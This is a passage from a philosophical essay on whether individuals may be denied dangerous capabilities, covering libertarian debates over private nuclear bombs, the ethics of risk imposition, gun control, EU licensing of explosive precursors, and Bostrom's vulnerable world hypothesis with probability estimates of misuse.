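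Block and Block also consider someone much like Bobby, who wants a hydrogen bomb purely to contemplate it. They would let him have the casing but not a live bomb, because if it went off he could not confine the harm to himself or to a wrongdoer. Nobody could confine the harm from an exploding nuclear power station either, yet they think power stations are legitimate, along with aircraft and laboratories that experiment with deadly viruses. They explain the difference by saying that the bomb is a weapon and the others are not.

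If the owner says that his bomb is an art object, somebody has to decide whether it is a weapon. Block and Block compare him to a man who runs at a stranger with a raised knife, shouting "Kill!". The stranger shoots him dead and then learns that he was an actor rehearsing with a rubber knife. They think the stranger acted in self-defence, and they infer that if anyone's subjective view counts, it is the view of the person under threat. So the neighbours' opinion of the bomb outweighs its owner's. They add that the neighbours could not use the same argument to ground all airliners, because no reasonable person thinks of an airliner as a weapon.

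### Buying the neighbours' consent

Mises Wire's *How Property Rights — Properly Understood — Limit the Spread of WMDs* replies directly to Freiman using Rothbard's view that all rights are property rights, without relying on the word "weapon". On this view, for example, a landlord may forbid tenants to store bombs without violating their right to bear arms, because the landlord owns the building.

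For people who own their homes, the model is Rothbard's airport. An airport that opens surrounded by empty land acquires a right to make a certain amount of noise, and people who later build houses beside it can't make it stop. If the houses were there first, the airport has to buy that right from their owners. A right to impose danger is acquired in the same way. Bobby may keep his bomb if he lives so far away that an accident would harm nobody else, or if he buys permission from everyone an accident could reach. In a town, buying permission would almost certainly cost too much, but he can safely store a rifle next door to other people.

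The consent rule explains better than the density rule why the neighbours can complain that Bobby has made their homes less safe without asking them. But it is very demanding, because any one person in a city of a million could refuse, and small children could not validly agree. Requiring everyone's permission for every risk of death would also stop people from driving. Defenders of the rule therefore need to say which risks are large enough to require consent, a problem Nozick worked on at length. The reply to Freiman avoids this problem by assuming that the bomb is as risky as he says.

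### Can merely having a bomb wrong anyone?

All these replies assume that Bobby can wrong his neighbours just by keeping the bomb. Fegley and Dominiak (2021), in *Property Rights and Gun Control*, deny this. As libertarians, they hold that people have rights only against being treated in certain ways, so only an act can violate a right. They regard possession as a status, a relation between a person, a thing and everybody else, rather than an act. They cite the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who argues that laws against possession really punish people for acquiring the thing or failing to get rid of it.

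Acquiring a bomb *is* an act, but Fegley and Dominiak argue that it threatens nobody, because Bobby can do it in secret and it is not an imminent attack. Nobody can therefore attack him and claim self-defence. They compare this to the case of a woman whose husband has beaten her and will very likely do so again. They say that killing him in his sleep is not self-defence, because no attack was under way.

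They also deny that the neighbours' fear can justify a ban. They imagine a neighbour called Karen, who thinks that the owner of an AR-15, a semi-automatic rifle, is as likely to become a mass murderer as the owner of a bomb. If fear were a good enough reason, Karen could have the rifle banned. Block and Block might answer that people can aim a rifle. But then Karen has to trust its owner to shoot straight, while the bomb's owner only has to refrain from setting it off, which takes much less skill. The actor with the rubber knife had done nothing forbidden, so the stranger violated his rights. A reasonable mistake might excuse the stranger from punishment, but it would not justify the killing.

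Walter Block, the economist of the pair, still maintained in *Rejoinder to Fegley and Dominiak on Property Rights and Gun Control* (Block, 2023) that possessing a nuclear weapon violates rights in itself. *Reply to Block on Property Rights and Gun Control* (Fegley and Dominiak, 2025) reprints much of his case before answering it. Block points out that a kidnapper with a victim in the basement is merely "possessing" someone, yet is obviously committing a crime. He also argues that nobody may swing their arms where they might hit another person's nose, and a live bomb in a city basement seems to him as imminent a danger as there could be. He thinks Karen has missed an enormous difference between the two weapons, because a rifle's owner can use it against criminals alone, while a bomb kills everyone for miles.

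Fegley and Dominiak reply that the kidnapping was the act of locking the victim up, and the continued confinement is its effect. Otherwise the kidnapper would be kidnapping while he slept, and if he died just after turning the key, he would still be kidnapping two years later. They say Block assumes what he has to prove about imminence. They also accuse him of inconsistency. Block has long argued that blackmail should be legal because two legal acts can't combine into an illegal one. Yet he thinks it legal to live on Earth and legal to own a bomb (on Jupiter), but illegal to do both. They admit that this inconsistency doesn't show his conclusion is wrong.

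They are right about Karen. People fear all sorts of things, and Block himself ends up appealing to what a bomb would do, not to how people feel about it. But their argument about possession fails. Whether keeping someone in a basement for two years is an act or a status, the kidnapper has to let his victim out, and anyone else may break down the door. So even if possession is a status, other people need not tolerate it. Bobby also acted, because he built the bomb.

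The point about imminence is weak for a different reason. A harm need not be as imminent if we can prevent it by milder means. The law demands an imminent attack before it lets people *kill* in self-defence, and nobody has to kill Bobby. Even if the woman may not kill her sleeping husband, the police may surely take away his gun while he sleeps.

If Bobby's trophy bomb contains no plutonium, his neighbours have nothing left to complain about once they learn this. If it does, a burglar, a careless guest or a bad month in Bobby's life could kill them all, and that has been true since the day he finished it, whether or not they knew. So possession alone can wrong people by exposing them to serious danger without a good enough reason. Bobby's good intentions reduce the danger but don't remove it. Exposing someone to such a danger seems to wrong them even if no harm results, as when a man plays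 Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger and hits an empty chamber.

### Letting Bobby keep it

Watner accepts the conclusion that Freiman thought absurd. In *From Slingshot to Nukes*, written in 2005, he argues that people own whatever they make from justly acquired materials, including nuclear bombs. He advocates nonviolence and admits that this position may look strange coming from him. He considers it irrelevant whether anyone could use a nuclear bomb purely in defence, because people can own things without using them. He holds that owners are always responsible for how they use a bomb, as they are with a car or a knife.

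The comparison with cars is unconvincing because a driver who runs someone over can usually be found and held liable, while Bobby would probably die along with his victims.

Watner also reports an argument by the newspaper writer Vin Suprynowicz that individual Americans must have a right to nuclear weapons, because the US government has them, it has only the powers the people delegated to it, and nobody can delegate a right they lack. The reasoning works equally well in reverse. If no individual has the right, the government doesn't either, which is roughly what Rothbard thought.

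Watner quotes the libertarian philosopher Hans-Hermann Hoppe as wanting no restrictions on private weapons, but Hoppe later advised on a code that restricts some of them. Under the code, published by Kinsella (2025) in *The Universal Principles of Liberty*, anyone who possesses a "device of mass destruction" that foreseeably endangers innocent people counts as a standing threat. The owner can rebut this by proving to everyone affected, or to a neutral arbiter, that "robust safeguards eliminate substantial risk of wrongful harm". A device counts as one of mass destruction if its damage is foreseeably mass-lethal and its "ordinary functioning cannot discriminate between aggressor and bystander".

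### Power stations, airliners, viruses and tools

A criterion that bans Bobby's bomb is no use if it also bans everything else that could kill a lot of people, or if it allows things that are just as bad. A nuclear power station fails the test of whether all possible harm can be confined, because its operator can't confine the fallout from a bad accident. It passes Kinsella's definition, because it ordinarily makes electricity. It would probably fail the consent rule if there were already towns nearby, since one resident could block it. Fegley and Dominiak would allow it unless the neighbours had some agreement against it, but they would allow the bomb on the same terms.

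An airliner is a harder case for the consent rule, because no airline could get permission from everyone under its routes. It is an even harder case for the idea that we can tell weapons from other things by looking at them. Block and Block wrote in 2000 that, kamikaze pilots apart, nobody could consider airplanes weapons "by any stretch of the imagination". The next year hijackers flew three airliners into buildings. Governments responded with stronger cockpit doors and stricter passenger checks, and people kept flying. The airliner was still the same kind of object, but the risk of misuse had turned out to be larger than people thought, and there were ways to reduce it.

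A vial of a deadly virus can be a research sample or a weapon, depending on what somebody does with it. A rule based on the owner's purpose would let an amateur keep smallpox at home as long as he only wanted to study it, and one based on the neighbours' fear would let them close a well-run laboratory. The density rule doesn't help much, because an infected person can leave the Sahara on a plane, and the consent rule would require the laboratory to get permission from most of humanity. Fegley and Dominiak suggest that people could sort themselves into communities with different rules about weapons. That might work for rifles, but Block objected that one community could put its bomb a foot from the next one's border, and a virus would spread across the border even if nobody intended it to.

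Kinsella's code handles a contagious virus better. The virus ordinarily infects whomever it reaches, so its holder must prove that the safeguards are good enough. A laboratory with sealed rooms and trained staff might be able to do that, unlike the man with the fridge. An essay that won a Mises Institute student prize in 2026 reaches a similar conclusion about a vial of plague and extends it to computer worms, which researchers may study on isolated machines but not release.

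The code's definition also fails in the last case, a hypothetical machine that makes any chemical its owner asks for, from insulin to nerve gas. Almost everyone who has one makes medicine. The machine is not a weapon, and its ordinary use harms nobody. Like any general-purpose tool, it also passes Rothbard's test, because its owner can use it without hurting bystanders. Yet if a million people had these machines, some might make nerve gas.

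Calling the machine a weapon because people can make weapons with it would condemn far too much, since every powerful tool is a potential weapon, as the prize essay notes, following the mathematician Norbert Wiener. We could instead allow the machine and ban only the nerve gas, which works if there is time to stop someone between making the gas and releasing it. Block and Block came close to this problem when they asked whether a bomb's trigger must be a mile, ten feet or a millimetre from the rest of the bomb for the owner to be within the law. They found no real solution and left it to the judgment of a reasonable person. With the machine, the equivalent of that distance is the time it takes to make the gas, which might be an afternoon. If the owner can make a weapon that quickly, it matters very little whether what they have now counts as one.

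Parts of the other criteria still hold. The right of self-defence gives nobody a claim to a device that nobody could ever rightly use in defence, though a rightful defensive use is not enough to establish a claim. Distance from other people matters because it reduces the danger to them, and consent matters because people may accept dangers to themselves. The code is right to take safeguards into account and to make anyone who holds something that could kill thousands prove that its safeguards work. But it should cover anything that foreseeably puts many people in serious danger, including through misuse by its owner or a thief, not only things that kill indiscriminately when they work as designed.

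Freiman is therefore partly right. We can't work out from a theory of rights how dangerous the machine would be in a million homes, or how much of that danger a built-in block on nerve gas would remove, because these are questions of fact. But someone still has to decide how much danger the neighbours must accept so that other people can have medicine, and the neighbours may have rights that aren't overridden just because the total benefits exceed the total harms.

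## May the innocent majority be restricted because a few would do harm?

An amateur goldsmith uses nitric acid to test scraps of gold. A few people use the same acid to make explosives, so her government bans the public from buying strong solutions of it. She can fairly complain that she has never hurt anyone, that she never will, and that nobody has any evidence against her. The government restricts her only because it cannot tell her apart from the bombers. Most gun owners could make the same complaint about a gun ban, and so could most of the people who would like to use Mythos.

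Such bans differ from punishment, though people sometimes call them collective punishment, because they neither respond to a crime nor blame anyone for one. The goldsmith loses her acid, but her reputation is intact. She is still worse off than a defendant in one respect, because a defendant goes home if the court finds him innocent, while under a total ban she could prove her innocence to everyone and still not get the acid.

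The ban also differs from stopping a known attacker, because police who arrest a man on his way to bomb a station have evidence about him, and he loses nothing he had a right to. Mill thought that anyone may step in when a person is "evidently preparing to commit a crime". He also accepted special penalties for drunkenness for people already convicted of drunken violence. Both depend on something the person has done. Quarantine is closer to the goldsmith's case, since it confines innocent people, but an infected person might infect others. The goldsmith endangers nobody as long as she locks the bottle away, although only she can be sure of that.

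### Mill's reasons for preferring a register

Mill addressed this complaint when he discussed poisons. He preferred labels and a register of buyers to a ban, because a ban would also stop people from buying poisons for lawful uses. Signing the register takes an honest buyer a few minutes, and if a poisoner signs it, the shopkeeper has a record of his name and his false statement of purpose. Mill compared this to the signatures and witnesses that the law requires for some contracts, and borrowed Jeremy Bentham's term for it, "preappointed evidence".

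But no register of poison sales stops every poisoner, and Mill says little about the people who bear the remaining risk. If a shop sells to everyone who signs, its customers' neighbours face a risk of poisoning that they never agreed to. Whether that wrongs them depends on when imposing a risk is wrong.

### Between driving and Russian roulette

A society cannot restrict everything that risks harm, but it cannot always wait for harm to occur either. Everyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that somebody there will die, so a strict right against risk would make human society impossible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007). Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, makes a similar argument against philosophers who refuse to add up harms to different people. She argues that their principles work only for a few odd cases,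 and would rule out all action if they covered the ordinary conduct that causes most unintended harm. But if imposing a risk were wrong only when harm resulted, a man who played Russian roulette on strangers would do nothing wrong until the gun went off.

*Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974) explains why believers in natural rights can't easily accept what seems the obvious compromise, a threshold of expected harm. Under this rule, an act would violate your rights if the probability of its harming you, multiplied by the size of the harm, reached a certain level. Those who believe in natural rights think that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so the threshold can't be higher than a penny's worth of harm. If we value a death at ten million dollars, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone is an expected harm of one penny, so the rule would forbid much driving.

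Perhaps we should judge a risk by how abnormal the harm would be, rather than by how probable it is. Smith (2024) draws this distinction in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*. When a careful driver kills someone, there must be some explanation, such as a burst tyre. When someone is killed in Russian roulette, no such explanation is needed. The distinction fits our reactions to these two cases well. It helps less with a shop that sells acid to a million people, because each bombing would be abnormal, yet the shopkeeper should expect one sooner or later.

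### Nozick's taxi fares

Nozick's own answer starts with the value of the risky activity. Trains and mines may endanger a passer-by as much as Russian roulette with a great many chambers would, but we allow them because they are useful. He then considers someone with epilepsy who wants to drive and might do so for a lifetime without hurting anyone. Other people cannot know that in advance, but Nozick asks "why should he bear the full burden of our inability?" He concludes that they may forbid him to drive if they compensate him for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis.

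The principle usefully limits bans. If the extra safety is worth less to a ban's supporters than the ban would cost the people it disadvantages, nobody will be willing to pay the compensation, and there will be no ban.

Nozick thinks we owe compensation only to people whom a prohibition leaves badly off compared with the normal situation. We would owe nothing to the man with the revolver, or to a manufacturer who loses a dangerous process but has other ways to make a profit. To apply this rule, we must decide what is normal, and Nozick admits that almost any act can pass as normal under some description. Russian roulette, for example, can be described as "having fun", though it is a dangerous way of doing so. He also admits that he hasn't fully worked out the principle. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, objects that Nozick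 relies, without saying so, on restricted natural rights, when his libertarian opponents believed in stronger ones.

Under Nozick's view, the goldsmith would probably get no compensation, because hardly anyone tests gold at home and she can still do most of what other people do. But her claim is in one way stronger than the driver's, because people have no information about her like the fact that makes him more dangerous than the average driver.

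### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) starts by giving each person who faces the danger a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others. He then asks when that right can be overridden and tries a series of rules, each fixing a fault in the one before.

Hansson would allow people to exchange risks, so that you may endanger me with your car if I may endanger you with mine. The risks can be of different kinds. Someone who lives near one factory and buys the products of another takes part in the same exchange as a person in the opposite position. This proposal is meant to avoid the problems of two simpler rules. If a risk were allowed whenever the total benefits outweighed it, a factory could endanger its neighbours merely because its owners and customers gained more than the neighbours lost. If the benefit had to go to the person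 at risk, nearly all traffic would stop, since a stranger's trip across Stockholm does nothing for the pedestrians he passes.

A system of risk-taking can benefit the people exposed to the risks and still be unfair to them. For example, a society might give all the dangerous jobs to a lower class whose members were only slightly better off than they would be outside society. Hansson's final rule is therefore that a risk is acceptable if it belongs to an *equitable* system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

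Cars pass this test fairly easily, because nearly everyone benefits from them. Strong nitric acid in private kitchens benefits the neighbours much less, although the goldsmith presumably accepts some risk from their hobbies too. Hansson's rule is about people who bear risks, but it seems fair to apply it to people who bear restrictions as well. The goldsmith gives up her acid and gets some protection from other people's in return. That exchange is reasonable if the others have to give theirs up too, but not if her town council exempts people it favours.

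### Prospects before the event, losses after it

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, think we should act on principles that no one could reasonably reject. Each person objects only on their own behalf, so many people's headaches cannot together outweigh one person's death. Contractualists disagree about what to do when nobody knows who will suffer.

Endörfer's *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. He is one of ten million such people, each with a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of serious injury from falling aircraft parts. One day, debris takes off his arm. *Ex ante* contractualists judge people's prospects before the event, so they would consider Jeb's objection to air travel very weak, because a one-in-a-million risk is a small burden compared with giving up flying.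 *Ex post* contractualists look at the losses they expect people to suffer. The chance that all ten million escape injury is only about 1 in 22,000, and anyone who is hit will have lost much more than a traveller who has to stay at home, so on this view flying seems to be wrong.

Most people find that conclusion absurd, but the ex ante view also has odd results. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) describes a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. He will shoot either at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 made of heavy glass, which will crack and disfigure their occupants. Rüger rates the disfigured hostages' lives at 9.5 on a scale from 0 for death to 10 for full health. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary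 box, and their prospects are slightly better if the villain shoots at it (about 9.62, against 9.52). The ex ante view then allows Zeta to die, even though the only change is in what people can see.

*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting people's objections according to objective risk, not our ignorance. Zeta is already in the box, so her objection would keep its full strength. The proposal also helps the goldsmith, who looks like a risk only because we can't read her mind. It doesn't help a shop that sells to anyone, because some of its customers really are bombers, whether or not we can identify them.

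Endörfer mainly asks what we owe Jeb. Suppose that $500,000 would make up for his injury. Paying everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance has the same expected value for each person as paying $500,000 to anyone who loses an arm. On the ex ante view, Jeb therefore has no reason to prefer the second scheme. Endörfer calls it callous to tell him in the hospital that he has already had his 50 cents. He adds that ex post contractualists can allow flying after all if the victims get enough compensation.

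It seems best to decide whether to allow an activity based on people's prospects, and to use their actual losses only to decide what we owe them. Even considering actual losses doesn't automatically favour bans, because a ban also has victims, some of whom may die for lack of what was banned.

### The quarrel over guns

The main worry about banning guns is that it would restrict the innocent majority because a few would do harm. McMahan (2015), in *A Challenge to Gun Rights*, put gun homicides in the United States at around thirty a day, not counting suicides. He had already argued in a 2012 *New York Times* article for banning private guns "entirely, or almost entirely". Chopra (2012), in *Liberal Democracies and Armed Insurrections*, quotes that phrase and rejects the conclusion, but agrees with McMahan that gun ownership lacks the political benefits its keenest defenders claim.

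*Why Gun 'Control' Is Not Enough* (Turtle Talk, 2012) gives one of McMahan's reasons. When most citizens have guns, criminals get better guns and become quicker to use them. Gun owners may be safer with guns than without them, but everyone else becomes steadily more vulnerable. If he is right, even owners who never misuse a gun are part of a practice that makes life more dangerous for people who would rather not have one.

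McMahan also replied to Huemer's story of the accomplice who takes a victim's gun away just before a murder. He called the analogy defective because a ban would disarm attackers too, so people would need guns less often. He holds that security against attack matters most, and that self-defence is only one way to get it. Huemer's *Gun Rights and Noncompliance* still bases its answer to critics on the example of an innocent defendant whom a jury must not convict, even to prevent a deadly riot.

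That comparison works only if the ban sacrifices some people for others. The defendant gains nothing from his own conviction, but if a ban made everyone safer, including those who gave up their guns, nobody would be in his position. I doubt any real ban would do this. A woman in a remote farmhouse whose violent ex-husband has threatened to come back might be in more danger without a gun, even if the murder rate fell by half. McMahan's reply justifies a ban to most people but not to her, so the government owes her either an exemption or some other effective protection.

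LaFollette (2000) writes that if owning a gun were a fundamental right, a benefit to society would not be enough to justify gun control. He doubts that it is one, so he can give evidence of such benefits more weight than Huemer can. He suggests making gun owners strictly liable instead of banning guns. They would then have to pay for harm done with their guns even if they weren't at fault.

Buchanan and Stell, in *McMahan's Hazardous (and Irrelevant) Thought Experiment*, argue that whether to ban guns does not depend on whether there is a moral right to them. They overstate this, because a right raises the standard that a ban has to meet. But they are correct that disproving the right would not justify a ban. A ban that criminals ignored would be bad policy even if nobody had a right to a gun.

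### A test of proportionality

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any restriction that falls mostly on innocent people.

1. How large is the harm, how likely is it, and how much of it would the restriction prevent?
2. What would lawful users lose, including any lives that the technology would have saved?
3. Would a milder measure prevent nearly as much harm?
4. Do the people who gain safety compensate those whom the restriction leaves badly off?
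5. Is the burden shared fairly, so that people who pose the same danger face the same rule?

A restriction can fail on the third question alone, since there is no excuse for taking more from the goldsmith than safety requires. If no milder measure would do, the harm prevented has to be clearly greater than her loss, because she has done nothing to deserve it. How much greater depends on what she loses. A modest gain in safety can justify taking away a hobby, but it should not justify taking away a person's only defence against a murderer. Compensation and fair sharing can make an otherwise harsh restriction acceptable, but they can't justify one that doesn't work.

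The contractualist views can miss the size of a harm, so it has to be considered separately from likelihood. Suppose again that ten million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of dying. If the deaths are independent, about ten people will die. If the risk comes from a single explosion that would kill either everyone or no one, each person's prospects are the same, so the ex ante view treats the two cases alike. Endörfer's ex post view objects most firmly to harms that somebody is almost certain to suffer, so it may be more lenient about the explosion. That seems backwards, because after ten deaths the survivors can compensate the families and change the rules, but after the explosion there may be nobody left to do either. Hansson similarly argues that going by averages is sensible for road accidents, where luck evens out over thousands of cases, but not for nuclear war, where it can't.

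### Licences for explosive precursors

Explosive precursors are chemicals with ordinary uses that people can also turn into explosives. EU Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, forbids members of the public to buy, possess or use some of them above set concentrations. The limit for nitric acid is 3%, though member states may choose to license private individuals to have it at up to 10%. The limit for hydrogen peroxide, which is used to bleach hair and disinfect, is 12%, or up to 35% with a licence. States may not license private individuals to have ammonium nitrate fertiliser above the nitrogen limit.

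An authority considering an application must look at the applicant's need, whether a weaker solution or another substance would do, the storage arrangements, and the applicant's background, including criminal convictions. A licence lasts at most three years. Businesses don't need one, but they must tell the seller who they are, what trade they are in and what they want the chemical for. The seller keeps this record for 18 months, an arrangement very close to Mill's register. Sellers must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. In Great Britain, a private person needs a Home Office licence under the Poisons Act 1972, so the same statute now covers both Mill's problem and the goldsmith's.

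The harm is serious but limited. In July 2005, four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London with explosives made from hydrogen peroxide. Such attacks are rare, and it is hard to say how many licensing prevents, since a bomber can steal chemicals or pose as a tradesman. Anders Breivik set up a farm business and used it to buy fertiliser for the bomb that killed eight people in Oslo in 2011.

Most lawful users lose very little. Factories, farmers and hairdressers can still buy what they need, and shops sell the weaker solutions to anyone. A small number of hobbyists lose more, such as people who race model cars on fuel rich in nitromethane. The goldsmith is affected more than most, because the acid for testing gold is usually much stronger than 10%, so she will have to take her scraps to a jeweller.

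Mill's register alone would not be enough here, because the London bombers had no reason to care whether the police could trace their purchases afterwards. Buyers have to be checked before the sale. That is a reason to require licences, but it doesn't support the outright bans in countries that offer none. To justify their bans, those governments would have to show that licensed hobbyists elsewhere have been a danger, or that the expense of running a licensing office outweighs what hobbyists lose.

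The regulation offers hobbyists no compensation, and by Nozick's standard they are owed none, because going without strong acid leaves nobody badly off. Britain's practice of charging applicants a fee is harder to defend, because the check protects the public, who could reasonably pay for it. The same rules apply to everyone who asks for a licence, but the duty to report suspicious customers leaves more room for prejudice, since a nervous shopkeeper may find a foreign name suspicious.

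Overall, the licences pass the test, mainly because they burden honest people so little. Occasionally approving the wrong applicant is tolerable when the worst result is an attack on the scale of London's, but it would not be if one bottle could destroy the city.

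## Why could a tiny share of misusers be enough to justify withholding?

If one bottle of acid could destroy the city, a licensing office that approved a million honest goldsmiths and one bomber would have failed. The argument from numbers is that when enough people can misuse a power, and one misuse does enough damage, a catastrophe will happen even if nearly everyone is harmless.

### A libertarian's argument against liberty

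Michael Huemer, who defended the right to own a gun, is a libertarian. In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), he writes that until recently he knew of no very strong argument against libertarianism, but that he has now found one that is hard to answer. (He admits that he chose the title to attract clicks. He isn't defending concentration camps or censorship, only "a pretty intrusive state".) The argument runs roughly as follows:

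1. As technologies advance, they become more potent, so that they have larger effects, and more efficient, so that people need less money, time and skill to use them.
2. They also remain "pervertable", because whatever can do a great deal of good can do a great deal of harm.
3. If this continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything, cheaply and easily.
4. People are diverse, so among eight billion of them, at least one will think that destroying everything is a good idea.
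5. So if everyone is free to have such a technology, somebody will use it.

Huemer illustrates the second step with the jet airliner, which is useful to both travellers and hijackers because it harnesses so much energy. For the third, he imagines a cheap device that lets an amateur redesign living things. One owner might use it to make the cutest possible kitten, and another to make a virus as contagious as Covid-19 and as deadly as AIDS.

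Huemer thinks political freedom has been almost entirely good so far. Free societies may have more crime, but criminals could do only limited damage. A terrorist might kill hundreds of people, or in one extreme case thousands, but only governments could kill more than that. The fourth step doesn't require a low opinion of human nature either. Huemer thinks there are certainly people alive now who would destroy the world if they could.

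He also calculates that if humanity lasts another million years, with eight billion people alive at a time and each living 80 years, there will be 100 trillion future lives. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction then means an expected loss of 100 million lives. Philosophers disagree about whether people who don't yet exist should count in this way, but the argument doesn't depend on them, because extinction would also kill the eight billion people alive today.

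Huemer considers three remedies: controlling only the most dangerous technologies, building defences, and watching everyone all the time. He doubts that the first two would be enough, because nobody can foresee every threat. The third is the tyranny his title refers to. He lists a fourth, "A better alternative . . . ?", and asks his readers to fill it in. According to a comment in the forum thread *mike huemer on the case for tyranny*, he still had no satisfying answer in a 2021 interview, where he called this the strongest argument for a strong state.

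The third step is the weakest. It extends a trend, and the economist Robin Hanson doubts that the trend exists. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he writes that he has yet to see a data series in which small groups and individuals can do more damage over time. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of weapon lethality. The index rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

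So weapons have become far more potent without becoming much more useful to a lone killer. This is evidence against a steady progression towards Huemer's device. It is weaker evidence against a sudden jump, which the history of nuclear physics suggests is possible.

### Easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He argues that we have avoided drawing one so far through luck rather than care.

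Bostrom's main example is a counterfactual history in which anyone could make an atomic bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. In the example, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers the easy method and is horrified. He can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If he convinces the US government to ban nuclear physics, students whose departments have closed will speculate about the reason until some of them get it right. The government could confiscate glass, but shards would remain everywhere. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, nihilists, extortionists and people who want to see what happens destroy many cities, and the police execute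 anyone they catch with the materials.

Nobody in 1933 could have known that nuclear bombs would be so hard to make. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) points out that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so energy isn't what makes the weapons expensive. He also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium dust. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts fires out, and the idea of burning the planet's surface would seem absurd to them. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide down and release more oxygen, so once they learn enough chemistry, any of them could burn the whole surface with a little oxygen and a spark.

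Under Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts for more than a decade. Fifteen percent would now be about 1.2 billion people, and is more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined.

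The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world, and Bostrom defines it by three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when countries think their vital security interests are at stake.
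- **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Those few are the "apocalyptic residual". Because they would accept severe consequences for themselves, neither prison nor Mill's register of poison buyers would deter them. Bostrom's hypothesis also covers dangers that don't come from them, such as a weapon that gives governments a reason to strike first. But the apocalyptic residual is what matters for individual access, because its members could act without an army or a state if the technology were easy enough to use.

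Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. The rival view, which Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that it is extremely unlikely that anyone will ever find capabilities that make civilisation's end nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. Both are guesses about things that nobody has discovered. One possible clue is that we see no alien civilisations. *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) argues that this is because each one learns to rewrite its own genetic chemistry at about the time it reaches space, and then some individual designs a germ that kills everybody. But there are many other possible explanations, including that intelligent life is very rare, so the absence of visible aliens is poor evidence for this one.

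### The chance that somebody does it

How few misusers would be too many? Suppose that N people hold a dangerous power and that each of them, independently of the others, has a probability p of misusing it in a given year. One holder gets through the year without misusing it with probability 1 − p, and all N of them do so with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one misuse is therefore

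1 − (1 − p)^N, which for small p is roughly 1 − e^(−pN).

The product pN is the number of misuses to expect in a year.

| Holders | Chance that each misuses it in a year | Expected misuses a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1 in a billion | 8 | 99.97% |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.001 | 0.1% |

The people in the first row are a thousand times more trustworthy than those in the second, but there are so many of them that misuse is almost certain. The second row could describe the city where a million residents each keep a doomsday device in a cupboard. That city would last about a year on average. The people in the third row are no more trustworthy than those in the second, and the danger is much smaller only because fewer of them have the device. Even then, the chance of at least one misuse in a century is nearly 10%.

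For eight billion holders to have a 90% chance of getting through a century without a misuse, each holder's chance of misuse would have to be about 1.3 in 10 trillion a year, or one misuse in about 950 years across all of humanity. When a reader suggested changing people's genes or upbringing so that nobody would want to destroy the world, Huemer replied that some people kill themselves even though evolution shaped us to survive, and some commit murder even though culture teaches us not to. Genes and upbringing can make an act rare, but not rare enough if eight billion people can each destroy everyone.

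Making people somewhat better therefore helps very little when access is universal. If p in the first row fell by half, the chance of misuse within the year would still be 98%, and the average wait for the first misuse would rise from about six weeks to three months. With a thousand holders, the same improvement would halve the risk.

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who would use such technologies to cause mass destruction, would reduce the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%, because we don't know how destructive a black ball would be. It might let an average person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone alive, and he treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. There are nearly four such steps between a million and the whole population. Halving the number of attackers offsets less than a third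 of one step, so it would prevent devastation in only about one case in thirteen.

Reducing the number of people who hold a dangerous power is usually easier than improving those people. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a small number of closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, instead of letting everybody buy a machine that makes it. Biologists would still get their DNA, but far fewer people would control a machine that could produce a plague.

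### When the formula misleads

Real people don't all have the same p, but this makes little difference when the individual probabilities are small, because the result then depends almost entirely on their sum. Eight billion people who each have a one-in-a-billion chance of misuse are about as dangerous as eight people who are certain to misuse the power and 7,999,999,992 who never would. So the argument can still hold even if nearly everyone's p is zero.

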